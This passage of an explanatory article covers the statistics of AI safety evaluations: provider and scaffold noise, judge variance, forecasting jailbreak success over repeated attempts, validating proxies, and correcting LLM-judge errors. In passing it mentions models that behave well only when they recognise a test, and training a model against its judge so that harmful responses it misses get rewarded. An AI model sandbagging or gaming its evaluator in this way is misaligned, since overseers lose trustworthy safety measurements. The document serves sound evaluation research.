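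In a separate experiment on the version with 75% harmful advice, allowing 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, reducing the drift from 21 points to 5. The model rarely reached a bad position in its reasoning and then concealed it, since misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 cases. Kaplan suggests that the training data, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may instead restore the effect of the original safety training. The experiments do not show which explanation is right.

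The result with reasoning on also depends on how Kaplan handled unfinished replies. If Qwen used up its 8,000 tokens without answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again, up to three times. Even the version trained on correct advice ran out of tokens at least once on 30% of the prompts. When Kaplan instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the version trained on 75% harmful advice showed a detectable drift of about 4 points.

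Both models are small, Kaplan induced the drift deliberately, and most of the harmful shares have only one training run. Two reviewers, Kaplan and an AI assistant, checked the judge on 60 replies, and Kaplan labelled only 20 of those. The questions look like test questions, so the method could miss a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Unlike in the earlier study, Kaplan calculated the detectable changes and equivalence bounds after the experiments and had not set a margin beforehand. The 30-point gap in the models tested is too large for these problems to explain, but it is unknown whether reasoning hides as much in larger models.

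### Servers, scaffolds and providers

The unmodified Qwen's self-interest score varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which is as large as the change in the example. In one comparison, the score was 2.8 points lower on a later server, with an interval from −5.6 to −0.3. When Kaplan excluded replies that took no position, such as those where the model had misunderstood the question, the gap shrank to 0.3 points. The servers may therefore have had little effect on the behaviour Kaplan wanted to measure, but a developer who publishes the original score would still see it change.

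Adding prompts cannot remove this kind of error. Suppose the shift between two sessions has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Its square adds to the square of the paired standard error:

**SE(total) = √(1.33² + 1.5²) = 2.0 points**

The change in the example becomes −3.0 ± 3.9 points, even if all 500 prompts are unrelated. With unlimited prompts, the margin of error would still be 2.9 points. The better solution is to run both models in the same session on the same server, as Kaplan did in the comparisons with reasoning off.

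People who report benchmark results can also mistake ordinary noise for an effect of test conditions. *Why benchmarking is hard*, a post from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a test of OpenAI's gpt-oss on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. Scores under different prompts and temperatures ranged from 74% to 80%. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* attributed this range to changes in configuration. But Epoch AI had found that the differences were not statistically significant, and that scores varied about as much when the setup stayed the same.

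The scaffold, or harness, has a much larger effect. It is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. A developer who changes the model and the scaffold together cannot tell which changed the score. Using one standard scaffold for both models makes the comparison fairer, but it may not show what either model can do with the best tools.

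The company that hosts the model can matter even more. When Epoch AI tested the open model GLM-4.6 on GPQA-Diamond through 15 providers, scores ranged from around 80% to below 40%, according to The Decoder. Much of this gap came from service faults, because Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after up to three retries. Some providers limited the number of requests, and others returned empty or incomplete replies.

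On a safety test, the same faults could make a model look *safer*, because a judge usually labels an empty reply harmless. If the new model's provider returned nothing for a quarter of the 500 prompts, the model would get about 45 flags instead of 60 even if it were as harmful as the old one, which would account for the entire improvement in the example. Developers should report unanswered prompts separately.

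Settings can also fail to reach the model. Epoch AI found that when it used gpt-oss through the intermediary OpenRouter, Amazon's Bedrock service did not receive the requested reasoning effort, so performance was the same at all three levels. Given Kaplan's results, this is a serious concern for safety tests, because an evaluator could believe it had tested a model at high and low reasoning effort when it had run the same test twice.

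A provider can update a model without changing its name, so people who use the model through that provider may not know whether it has changed. In a study that Kaplan cites, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A gap between such tests could come from a new model, changed conditions or chance.

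### Are the usual standard errors 40% to 60% too small?

Repeat tests suggest that the judge adds little noise. When Kaplan had the judge label 600 replies a second time, 98.5% of the labels stayed the same. The judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons, and most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers. Kaplan therefore concludes that adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge would.

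Messing, by contrast, found that the choice of judge was the largest source of variance in a safety score. The two results are compatible because Kaplan measured how consistently one judge labels the same reply, while Messing measured how much different judges disagree. A judge that makes the same mistake every time is consistent but can still disagree with other judges. Repeated scoring by the same judge also contributed little in Messing's safety data, less than 0.5% of the variance of the average score.

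Across several applications, Messing estimates that the usual standard errors are 40% to 60% smaller than those that also account for choices such as the judge and the wording. Kaplan repeats that figure. If so, a correct interval for one model's score would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the usual one.

The claim does not hold for every kind of test. MMLU questions have an answer key, so Messing's analysis of MMLU needed no judge. In that analysis, the usual 95% intervals covered the true score 91% to 93% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, the standard errors were only about 8% to 14% too small.

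Messing's factors for widening an interval also don't apply to the *difference* between two models' scores. They describe how one model's score might vary if the evaluator had chosen another judge, and part of that error cancels when the same judge labels both models. The remaining error comes from any tendency of the judge to treat the two models differently, which Messing says the method does not separate out.

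A developer can check for such a tendency by having several judges label both models' responses and calculating the change under each judge. If the fall in the example is 2.6, 3.0 and 3.5 points under three judges, the choice of judge matters little. But if the results are a fall of 3 points, no change and a rise of 2 points, the announced improvement depends on which judge the developer picked.

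Using several judges also makes each model's own score more reliable. Messing calculates that averaging three judges reduces the standard error on the safety test by 38%. Using three wordings of the instructions as well reduces it by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge with one wording. The full experiment, with five wordings and eight repetitions, cost 120 times as much and reduced the error by only another 5%. But averaging cannot correct a wrong label when the judges all make the same mistake.

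## Converting one metric into another: how the error carries over

The invented test measured how often a single response to a harmful request gets flagged. Readers may want a different number, such as how often a persistent user would get a harmful answer within 50 attempts, or how the model would do on a longer and more expensive test. Converting the original score into one of these numbers can add errors that the interval around that score doesn't include.

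Some conversions use a formula that follows from the definitions of the two metrics. The result is exact if the formula's assumptions hold and its inputs are correct. Other conversions use a line or curve fitted to earlier models' scores on both metrics. An evaluator uses this fit to estimate a new model's score on one metric from its score on the other. The estimate is right only on average, because individual models deviate from the fit by different amounts.

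### From one attempt to many

If a prompt has a chance p of drawing a harmful response on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

**chance of at least one harmful response in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

If a single prompt has success rate p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Putting the average rate over many prompts into this formula overestimates the many-attempt rate unless all the prompts have the same rate. Suppose the average is 2%. If every prompt has a 2% chance, at least one of 50 attempts will succeed on about 64% of prompts. If 2% of the prompts always succeed and the rest never do, 50 attempts will succeed on only 2% of them. Real tests fall somewhere between these cases.

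A model can therefore improve on one metric and get worse on the other. Suppose 60 of the 500 prompts always draw a harmful response from the old model and the other 440 never do, while the new model has a 9% chance of responding harmfully on each attempt, whatever the prompt. The rate of harmful responses on single attempts falls from 12% to 9%, but the share of prompts that draw at least one harmful response in 50 attempts rises from 12% to 99%.

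Chouldechova and colleagues found a less extreme version of this example in real data. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 prompts from Llama 2 models under each of 49 sampling settings. The one-attempt rate stayed near 20% under most settings, while the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts varied much more. Under some settings, many prompts became less likely to succeed, but others rose from practically no chance to a small one, and a small chance per attempt can become a large one over 49 attempts.

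### Success rates with different targets

In the published comparison of 0.89 with 0.31 from the first section, one attack method had 392 attempts at each goal and the other had one. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the second method 392 attempts as well, chosen from the 500 candidate attacks it had already generated for each goal.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much repetition can achieve by itself. A study by Chu and colleagues had tried 17 attack methods about 50 times each on every goal, but had tried the unmodified requests only once. On Llama 2 7B, 31% of the unmodified requests succeeded. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of these requests 50 times, 83% of them got at least one response that counted as a success. The best attack method in the original study reached 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%.

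The 83% and the 88% are not directly comparable because the two teams used different judges. Some of the 160 requests were also harmless, which makes every rate in the study look worse than it should. The result still gives good reason to doubt that most of the 17 methods beat plain repetition on this model.

Chouldechova and colleagues say that success rates can be compared only if their target quantities are comparable and each score measures its target accurately. They define a target by what counts as a harmful response, which population of requests the claim is about, and what the attacker may do, including the number of attempts. Success rates can also differ in whether one attack has to work for every goal or can be tailored to each, and in whether the attacker tuned it on the same goals used in the test. Researchers' labels for these rates are often ambiguous. For example, one paper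 uses "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one attack succeeds, while another uses it for the overall success rate of the best attack.

Using the same procedure twice does not guarantee comparable results. If a developer trains the new model on a benchmark's questions, the old score and the new one no longer measure the same thing. Different procedures can also produce comparable results. A test of toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but both versions can measure the same thing if they share a definition of toxicity.

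Readers can seldom repair a mismatched comparison afterwards, because that takes detailed logs. A developer who has kept the result of every attempt can convert to any *smaller* number of attempts without assuming anything about how the prompts differ. If c of n logged attempts at a goal succeeded, the chance that a random k of them include at least one success is:

**1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)**

For example, a goal with 4 successes in 100 attempts has a ten-attempt rate of 35%. Averaging over goals gives the rate for the whole test. The formula does not work when k is larger than n, so a developer who wants the rate for more attempts than it made has to extrapolate.

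### Forecasting the effect of more attempts

Estimating each prompt's success rate separately and putting each estimate into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k avoids the overestimate that comes from using the average rate, but it tends to underestimate instead. Suppose a prompt has a 0.5% chance of success per attempt. There is a 61% chance that it will show no successes in 100 attempts, in which case the evaluator will forecast that it never succeeds. Yet in 1,000 attempts, it would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

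Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured this error on 159 HarmBench prompts. They tested every combination of three attack methods, two models and two judges, and used 100 attempts per prompt to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. The prompt-by-prompt forecasts were off by 12.0 percentage points on average. They were too low in 11 of the 12 combinations and exact in the other, where the rate was already 100%.

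Their own method assumes that the prompts' true success rates follow a beta distribution and fits it to the counts of successes, allowing for the noise in each count. Under this assumption, the share of prompts that have resisted every attempt shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of attempts and α comes from the fit. Starting from the rate observed at n attempts, the forecast is:

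**rate at N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at n attempts) × (n/N)^α**

If 40% of prompts succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 70%. This method's average error in the 12 combinations was 1.7 points, and the largest was 6.1.

Feng and colleagues calculate a confidence interval for the forecast by putting the ends of α's interval into the formula. If α has a standard error of 0.05, the interval in this example runs from 62% to 76%. This leaves out any error in the starting rate of 40% and any error from true rates that don't follow a beta distribution.

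The fit applies only to the prompts, attack method, model and judge that produced the data, so an evaluator can't reuse the old model's α for the new one. How fast risk grows with repeated attempts also differs between attack methods. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another with a single attempt but better with 15.

### How error passes through a conversion

Converting a metric with a formula changes the size of any error in it. If y = g(x), a small error in x is multiplied by the slope g′(x). Suppose a prompt has a 2% chance of success per attempt, and we convert this to the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts. The slope is 50 × 0.98⁴⁹, or about 19, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the per-attempt rate becomes an error of almost two points in the converted rate. For larger errors, converting both ends of the interval is safer. A per-attempt range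 of 1% to 3% becomes 39% to 78%.

When evaluators convert the scores of two models and subtract, the variance of the converted change is approximately:

**Var(Δy) ≈ g′(x_new)² Var(x_new) + g′(x_old)² Var(x_old) − 2 g′(x_new) g′(x_old) Cov(x_new, x_old)**

The last term is the reduction in variance from testing both models on the same prompts. If g is a straight line with slope b, the expression simplifies to b² times the variance of the measured change.

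A fitted relation adds errors of its own. Suppose an evaluator has run earlier models on both the cheap test and an expensive one, and found that the two scores are related by:

**y = a + bx + u**

Here x is the score on the cheap test, y is the score on the expensive one, and u is the residual, the amount by which a particular model departs from the line. For two models, the true change in y is:

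**Δy = bΔx + u_new − u_old**

The intercept a has dropped out, so an error in it does no harm to the comparison. An error in the slope grows with the size of the change. The residuals don't cancel unless the two models depart from the line in the same way. If they are independent and have standard deviation τ, the error in the converted change has variance:

**b² Var(Δx) + (Δx)² Var(b) + 2τ²**

Suppose the slope is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.1. The measured change of −3.0 points then converts to −2.4. The table uses the paired standard error of 1.33 points and a residual of 2 points per model.

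| Source of error | Formula | Variance in squared points |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error in the measured change | 0.8² × 1.33² | 1.13 |
| Error in the slope | 3.0² × 0.1² | 0.09 |
| Residuals of the two models | 2 × 2.0² | 8.00 |

Without the residuals, the result is −2.4 ± 2.2 points, a narrowly significant improvement. With them, it is −2.4 ± 6.0, an interval from −8.4 to +3.6, which includes zero. Adding prompts hardly helps, because the margin would still be 5.6 points with unlimited prompts. For the converted change to be significant, the score on the cheap test would have to fall by about 7.6 points instead of three.

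Successive models from one developer may have similar residuals, since they often share training data and methods. If the residuals have correlation r, the last term becomes 2τ²(1 − r). A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the margin to 4.5 points, and even a correlation of 0.9 would leave it at 2.8, so the interval would still include zero. An evaluator who wants to use the smaller margin has to estimate the correlation from earlier pairs of successive models.

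The slope itself can be biased. Sampling error in the earlier models' cheap-test scores makes the line from an ordinary least-squares fit too flat. Suppose those models' true scores have a standard deviation of 4 points and each measured score has a standard error of 1.45. A true slope of 0.8 would then come out at about 0.71 on average, and the developer's three points would convert to 2.1. Fitting methods that allow for error in the cheap-test scores can correct this.

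### Estimating the residual

The residual matters so much that evaluators need a good estimate of it. Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026), in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, offer a method that uses only summary statistics from past cases in which someone measured both the proxy and the target. The authors, who work at Meta, call each case a domain. A domain could be an experiment, a time period or, in this setting, an earlier model. The method has four steps:

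1. For each domain, subtract the direct estimate of the target from the proxy estimate.
2. Average these gaps to get ρ, the proxy's usual bias.
3. Calculate the variance of the gaps and subtract the average variance that sampling error would cause by itself. What remains is γ², the variance of the bias between domains. If it is negative, set it to zero.
4. In a new domain, subtract ρ from the proxy estimate and add γ² to its variance before calculating the interval.

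Suppose the gaps for a dozen earlier models have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and sampling error alone would produce 1.5 points. Then γ = √(2.5² − 1.5²) = 2.0 points, which is the residual assumed in the table. For a change between two models, ρ cancels, but γ² enters the variance twice, once for each model.

Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues tried this adjustment on reader comments from 25 online publications, using a text classifier to estimate the share of toxic comments on each. The classifier's 95% intervals overlapped the intervals from human labels for 64% of publications without the adjustment and 96% with it. The adjustment also widened the classifier's intervals from half the width of those from human labels to 1.3 times their width. Overlap is a lenient criterion, since two intervals can overlap when one of them misses the true value.

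In their simulations, some of which let the relation between proxy and target vary across domains, adding more data per domain eventually stopped narrowing the adjusted intervals. With only five domains, the estimates of ρ and γ² were noisy, and the intervals sometimes contained the true value too rarely. Bootstrapping over domains reduced this problem. No version of the method can correct for a new domain that differs drastically from all past ones.

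### Checking a conversion before using it

*proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that Meta uses to decide whether a proxy is good enough. The package has 46 checks at four levels. Meta applies them to business experiments and content moderation, but the same questions arise for AI tests.

| Level | Question for an AI test | Examples of checks |
|---|---|---|
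| Representativity | Do the responses with direct measurements resemble those the claim is about? | differences in average characteristics, effective sample size after reweighting |
| Unit | Does the proxy agree with the direct measurement on single responses? | correlation, average error, calibration |
| Estimate | Does it give the same overall result for one model? | bias, coverage of the interval, agreement on the direction of an effect |
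| Domain | Does the relation hold from one model to another? | slope, variation between domains, error on a domain left out of the fit |

The order matters because an unrepresentative sample can invalidate everything that follows. One Meta team wanted to estimate what share of accounts on a messaging platform were scams. Experts labelled about 42,000 accounts and judged 31.9% to be scams, but the sample came from a review queue full of accounts that had already aroused suspicion. After the team reweighted the sample to resemble the whole platform, the figure was 3.0%, though this estimate is also uncertain because it depended heavily on a few accounts. Without the reweighting, a standard correction applied to one of three candidate proxies gave 10.7%. The team rejected all three proxies. An AI developer would run the same risk by validating a conversion only on responses that its judge had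 already flagged.

A proxy can also be good enough for one use but not another. A Meta team wanted to predict how experiments would affect unpaid bills, which take more than 60 days to show up. Across 27 comparisons from 22 experiments, the predicted and actual effects were closely related, with a slope of 0.98 and an R² of 0.82 (the share of variation in the actual effects that the predictions explained). The relation did not vary detectably between experiments. But when the team left out each comparison in turn and predicted it from the others, the average error was 0.84, about twice the typical standard error of the actual effects. They decided to use the proxy to judge the direction of an effect but not its size.

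Even the direction is somewhat uncertain. The proxy and the direct measurement agreed on it in 23 of 27 comparisons, or 85% (Wilson interval 68% to 94%). Mistakes are most likely when the true effect is small, which is when people most need help telling an improvement from a deterioration. Darmon and colleagues also altered the published figures to protect confidential data, though they say the relative sizes and conclusions are unchanged.

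The left-out comparisons matter because a line usually fits the data used to produce it better than new data. For AI models, the most realistic check is to fit the relation on models released before a certain date and test it on later ones, since this is how a developer would use it. Leaving out models at random is an easier test, because the fit may still include a closely related model for each one left out.

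Evaluators should measure the error on *changes* as well as on levels. The published results of Feng and colleagues show why. For each attack method and judge, one can subtract GPT-4.1-mini's success rate at 1,000 attempts from that of Llama-3.1-8B, and compare the true gap with the forecast one:

| Forecasting method | Average error for one model | Average error for the gap between models |
|---|---|---|
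| Prompt by prompt | 12.0 points | 7.8 points |
| Beta distribution | 1.7 points | 2.7 points |

The prompt-by-prompt forecasts are nearly always too low, so some of their error cancels in the subtraction. The better method's errors have no such pattern, and they add up. For one attack method and judge, Llama's true rate was 0.6 points below GPT-4.1-mini's, but the forecasts put it 6.3 points above. Six gaps are too few to establish how often this happens, but they show that forecasts with small errors on levels can still get the direction of a small change wrong.

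An interval around the fitted line is the wrong one to report. It shows how well the evaluator knows the *average* relation, whereas the claim concerns one particular model. If s is the standard deviation of the residuals in a fit to m models, the two standard errors at the centre of the data are:

**SE(line) = s × √(1/m)**

**SE(prediction) = s × √(1 + 1/m)**

With 20 models and a residual standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% interval is ±0.9 points for the line and ±4.3 points for a new model. Adding models to the fit shrinks the line's interval towards zero, but the interval for a new model never falls below ±3.9 points. The prediction interval for a change must include the residuals of both models, as in the earlier formula.

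Some prediction intervals are still too narrow. The interval in Darmon and colleagues includes the proxy's sampling error and the variation between domains, but not the uncertainty in the fitted slope, intercept and variance. This omission matters little when there are many domains. They consider the checks between domains unreliable with fewer than five domains, and the estimates stable with ten or more. When there are about 30 or fewer, they recommend bootstrapping over domains to get the intervals.

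Evaluators can check an interval's coverage by counting how many models outside the fit have direct results that fall inside it, but this takes more models than most evaluators have. If the intervals really cover only 80% of new models, there is still a 38% chance that at most one of ten models will miss, meaning its direct result falls outside its interval. Pairing the ten models in every way gives 45 changes to check, but these are far from independent because each model appears in nine of them. The direct results also contain sampling error, so a near miss may come from the direct measurement rather than the conversion.

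If a proxy passes these checks, correcting it can make the estimate worse. A common correction shifts the proxy's average by the average gap between proxy and direct labels in a sample of n responses. Darmon and colleagues prove that this reduces the expected squared error only if the proxy's bias is larger than σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the gap across responses. With 100 labelled responses and a σ of 0.3, the bias has to exceed 0.03, or three percentage points. Their result assumes that the proxy average and the correction come from separate samples, or that the labelled sample is comparatively small. It also doesn't address coverage, which is how often the interval contains the true value. An uncorrected estimate may be closer to the truth on average, but in a large test its bias can still push the interval off the true value.

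None of these checks covers a model outside the range of the data. If every model in the fit had a harmful-response rate between 10% and 30% on the cheap test, they provide no evidence about whether the line flattens or bends at 9%. This is common for safety claims, because a model that is safer than all its predecessors is outside the range by definition. A new training method can also take a model outside the range, even if its score is ordinary. For example, training a model to refuse prompts like those in the cheap test may lower its score on that test without changing its score on the expensive one. A slope estimated from models that had no such training would then predict an improvement on the expensive test that didn't happen. In either case, the developer should report the change on the original scale and run the expensive test on at least the two models it wants to compare.

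## Correcting for the errors of an AI judge

The AI judge mislabels some responses, so the flagged rates of 12% and 9% must also be converted to true harmful rates. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. The formula Rogan and Gladen published for them in 1978 also works for AI judges.

### From the flagged rate to the harmful rate

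As in the first section, s is the judge's sensitivity, f the share of harmless responses it wrongly flags, and p the true harmful share. On average:

**flagged rate = s·p + f·(1 − p) = f + J·p**

Here J is s − f, or sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often has a J of 0. Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adopt for AI judges:

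**harmful rate = (flagged rate − f) / J**

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 on both models, so J is 0.87. The old model's corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.03)/0.87, or 10.3%, and the new model's is 6.9%. Both are lower than the flagged rates because harmless responses are so common that the judge's false flags outnumber the harmful responses it misses. With these error rates, the judge overstates any true rate below 23% and understates any rate above it.

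The correction also makes the improvement look larger. The drop goes from 3.0 percentage points to 3.4, and from a quarter of the old rate to a third. If the flagged rate is lower than f, the formula gives a negative rate. A flagged rate of 2% would become −1.1%, which means either that the flagged rate came out low by chance or that the assumed f is wrong for this model.

### Estimating the judge's error rates

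The developer has to estimate s and f from a calibration set, which consists of responses that carry both the judge's label and a trusted one, usually from a human expert. This adds uncertainty. For a flagged rate F on n responses, and a calibration set with m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless responses, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as:

**Var = [ F(1−F)/n + p²·s(1−s)/m₁ + (1−p)²·f(1−f)/m₀ ] / J²**

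With 100 harmful and 200 harmless responses in the calibration set, the standard error of the old model's rate rises from 1.45 points to 2.1. Most of the calibration error comes from f, because f applies to the 90% of responses that are harmless. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest a small pilot to find the best mix of labels. Here, the best split of 300 labels would be about 250 harmless responses and 50 harmful ones.

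More test prompts cannot remove the calibration error. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Even with unlimited test responses, it takes about 200 expert labels to get an interval 10 points wide.

The difference between two models is easier to estimate if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both, because f then cancels:

**change in harmful rate = change in flagged rate / J**

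With the paired standard error, the change in the example is −3.4 ± 3.0 points. Dividing by J increases the size of the change and its margin of error by almost the same factor, so the result is about as significant as before.

### When the judge's errors differ between the models

Now suppose the judge never flags a harmless response from the new model, perhaps because this model refuses in plainer language. Its specificity on the new model is then 1.00, and the new model's harmful rate is 0.09/0.90, or 10.0%. The old model's rate is still 10.3%, so the improvement shrinks to about 0.3 percentage points.

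A three-point difference in specificity is enough to do this because harm is rare. When about 10% of responses are harmful, each extra point in f raises the flagged rate by 0.9 points, while each extra point of sensitivity raises it by 0.1. For sensitivity alone to explain the improvement, the judge would have to flag 61% of the new model's harmful responses instead of 90%.

Comparing the judge's overall accuracy on the two models can miss a difference in its error rates. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the judge scored two equally unsafe systems at 46% and 60%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives 50% for both if each system's own error rates are used. Comparing J would also miss the difference, because J is 0.60 on both systems. An evaluator has to compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

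This can take a lot of labels. By the usual power formula, detecting a difference between specificities of 0.97 and 1.00 takes roughly 250 harmless responses from each model. Detecting a difference between 0.97 and 0.98 takes about 3,800, although a difference that small could account for almost a third of the announced improvement. If the developer doesn't assume equal error rates and labels a separate calibration set of 300 responses for each model, the change becomes −3.4 ± 4.7 points and is no longer significant.

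Experts can check the judge with less labeling by relabeling only the 105 responses it flagged. If the judge's specificity is 0.97 on both models, they should confirm about 47 of the old model's 60 flags and 31 of the new model's 45. If it is 1.00 on the new model, they should confirm all 45. This check finds false flags but not the harmful responses that the judge missed, so experts also need to label a random sample of the unflagged responses.

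### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the experts' labels only to measure the judge's errors. If the experts label a random sample of the model's own responses, their labels are also direct evidence of how often the model is harmful. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this evidence. An improved version, PPI++, works like this for the old model:

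1. Experts label a random sample of the responses. Suppose they label 100 of the 500 and find 12 harmful, a rate of 12%.
2. The developer calculates the judge's flagged rate in the sample and in the remaining responses. Suppose the judge flagged 14 of the 100 (14%) and 46 of the other 400 (11.5%).
3. By the judge's labels, the sample is 2.5 points more harmful than the rest, so the experts' 12% is probably too high. The developer corrects it by a fraction λ of the gap:

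**harmful rate = experts' rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in the rest − flagged rate in the sample)**

4. The developer chooses the λ that minimizes the variance. For m labelled and n unlabelled responses, this is:

**λ = n/(n + m) × Cov(expert's label, judge's label) / Var(judge's label)**

With the error rates assumed above, λ is 0.61 and the estimate is 10.5%. Setting λ to 1 would give the original PPI. As the judge gets worse, λ approaches 0, so with a useless judge the estimate uses only the experts' labels. For such a judge, the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by a J close to zero, which magnifies every error.

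In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that, in large samples, PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen with any imperfect judge that is better than chance, and that PPI++ with the best λ does at least as well as any other standard method. The table applies their formulas to the old model, with 100 expert labels and 400 other responses.

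| Method | Standard error, good judge (0.90 and 0.97) | Standard error, poor judge (0.60 and 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' labels alone | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.9 points | 27 points |
| PPI | 2.5 points | 6.0 points |
| PPI++ | 2.1 points | 3.0 points |

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, where the true rate at which people preferred one model was known. In place of experts' labels, they used people's votes on a random 10% of the comparisons, fewer than 50 in each case. The two AI judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true rate about as often as they should. Those from Rogan–Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, which made them almost uninformative. In some cases, intervals from the judges' uncorrected labels never contained the true rate.

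Rogan–Gladen has one advantage over PPI++, which needs a random sample of the responses that the claim is about. It can use a calibration set with a different share of harmful responses, such as an archive of old attacks. Lee and colleagues show that it stays valid in this case if s and f are the same in both sets. The same condition applies to the tempting shortcut of labelling one model's responses and reusing the error rates for every later model.

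### A difference with the wrong sign

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined what happens when evaluators reuse a calibration set in this way. If they apply one model's error rates to another, the bias in the second model's corrected rate is:

**bias = [ p·Δs + (1 − p)·Δf ] / J**

Here p is the second model's true rate, Δs and Δf are its error rates minus the first model's, and J comes from the first model. In the example with a specificity of 1.00, Δf is −3 points and the bias is −3.1 points, the gap between the false 6.9% and the true 10.0%.

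Fiedler simulated two models whose true scores differed by five points. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, Rogan–Gladen with shared calibration was more biased than the uncorrected labels, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ with separate calibration remained reliable. The simulations favored the methods because the judge's errors exactly followed the pattern the methods assume.

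Fiedler then compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro. The judge received each model's reasoning without its final answer and assessed whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. MMLU-Pro has an answer key, so the true difference between the two models was known. The table shows Gemma's score minus Qwen's, in points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

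| Method | Maths (true difference +0.3) | Biology (true difference +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected labels | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

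In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared calibration put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval far from zero. The judge had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also reversed the order, with a difference of −21.8 points. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the gap. Fiedler split the questions into calibration and test sets only once, so some of that error may be due to an unlucky split.

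Fiedler proposes two checks before trusting a corrected score. The evaluator should report J for each model with a confidence interval, and the difference in J between the models. A low J makes any correction unstable, and a clear difference in J means the models cannot share a calibration set. If either check fails, the evaluator should weaken the claim instead of choosing the method that gives the most favourable answer.

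These checks clearly showed a problem in biology, where J was only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. They missed the problem in maths, where J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen and the interval for the difference included zero, but shared calibration still produced a false result. Checking the two error rates separately would have helped, because the judge's sensitivity was 6 points lower for Gemma (interval 2 to 10 points). Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity as well as J, and they deserve at least as much attention.

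### Do the errors cancel in a before-and-after comparison?

Even if developers skip all of this, using the same judge for both models can partly cancel its errors. If s and f are the same for both models, the judge only shrinks the measured change, so a significant fall in the flagged rate is good evidence of a real fall. Equal error rates are more plausible for successive models from one developer, which often write in similar ways, than for two unrelated models.

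Even then, the errors cancel only when one rate is subtracted from the other. They still affect a percentage reduction, which is why the fall of a quarter in the example became a fall of a third.

Fiedler's results directly test whether a judge's errors cancel when two models are compared. With law and engineering added to maths and biology, and two judges for each subject, there are eight comparisons. The 95% interval from the uncorrected labels missed the true difference in six of them. In the other two, the uncorrected difference was almost exactly right because the judge had misjudged both models by similar amounts, which Fiedler attributes to luck. The other judge's uncorrected difference was off by 6.6 points in law and 8.1 in engineering. These were weak judges comparing models from different developers, so a good judge comparing two versions of one model should do better. But the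 improvement in the example is only three points, which could result from a much smaller failure of the errors to cancel.

The judge's errors are least likely to cancel out when the new model writes differently from the old one. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Mazeika and colleagues in which measured attack success rates fell as responses got longer, and suggest that judges may make different errors on long responses. They also cite evidence that AI models favour their own writing when they act as judges. A developer that uses one of its own models as the judge should therefore check whether that judge is more lenient with the newer version.

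A safety update can also change the kind of harm. Suppose the judge catches all blatantly harmful responses and half of the subtle ones, and never flags a harmless one. If the old model gives 60 blatant responses and the new model gives 30 blatant and 30 subtle ones, the number flagged falls from 60 to 45, even though the number of harmful responses has not changed. The risk of such a false improvement is greatest if the developer trained the new model against this judge or a similar one, since the training rewards any response that the judge passes, including harmful ones it misses.

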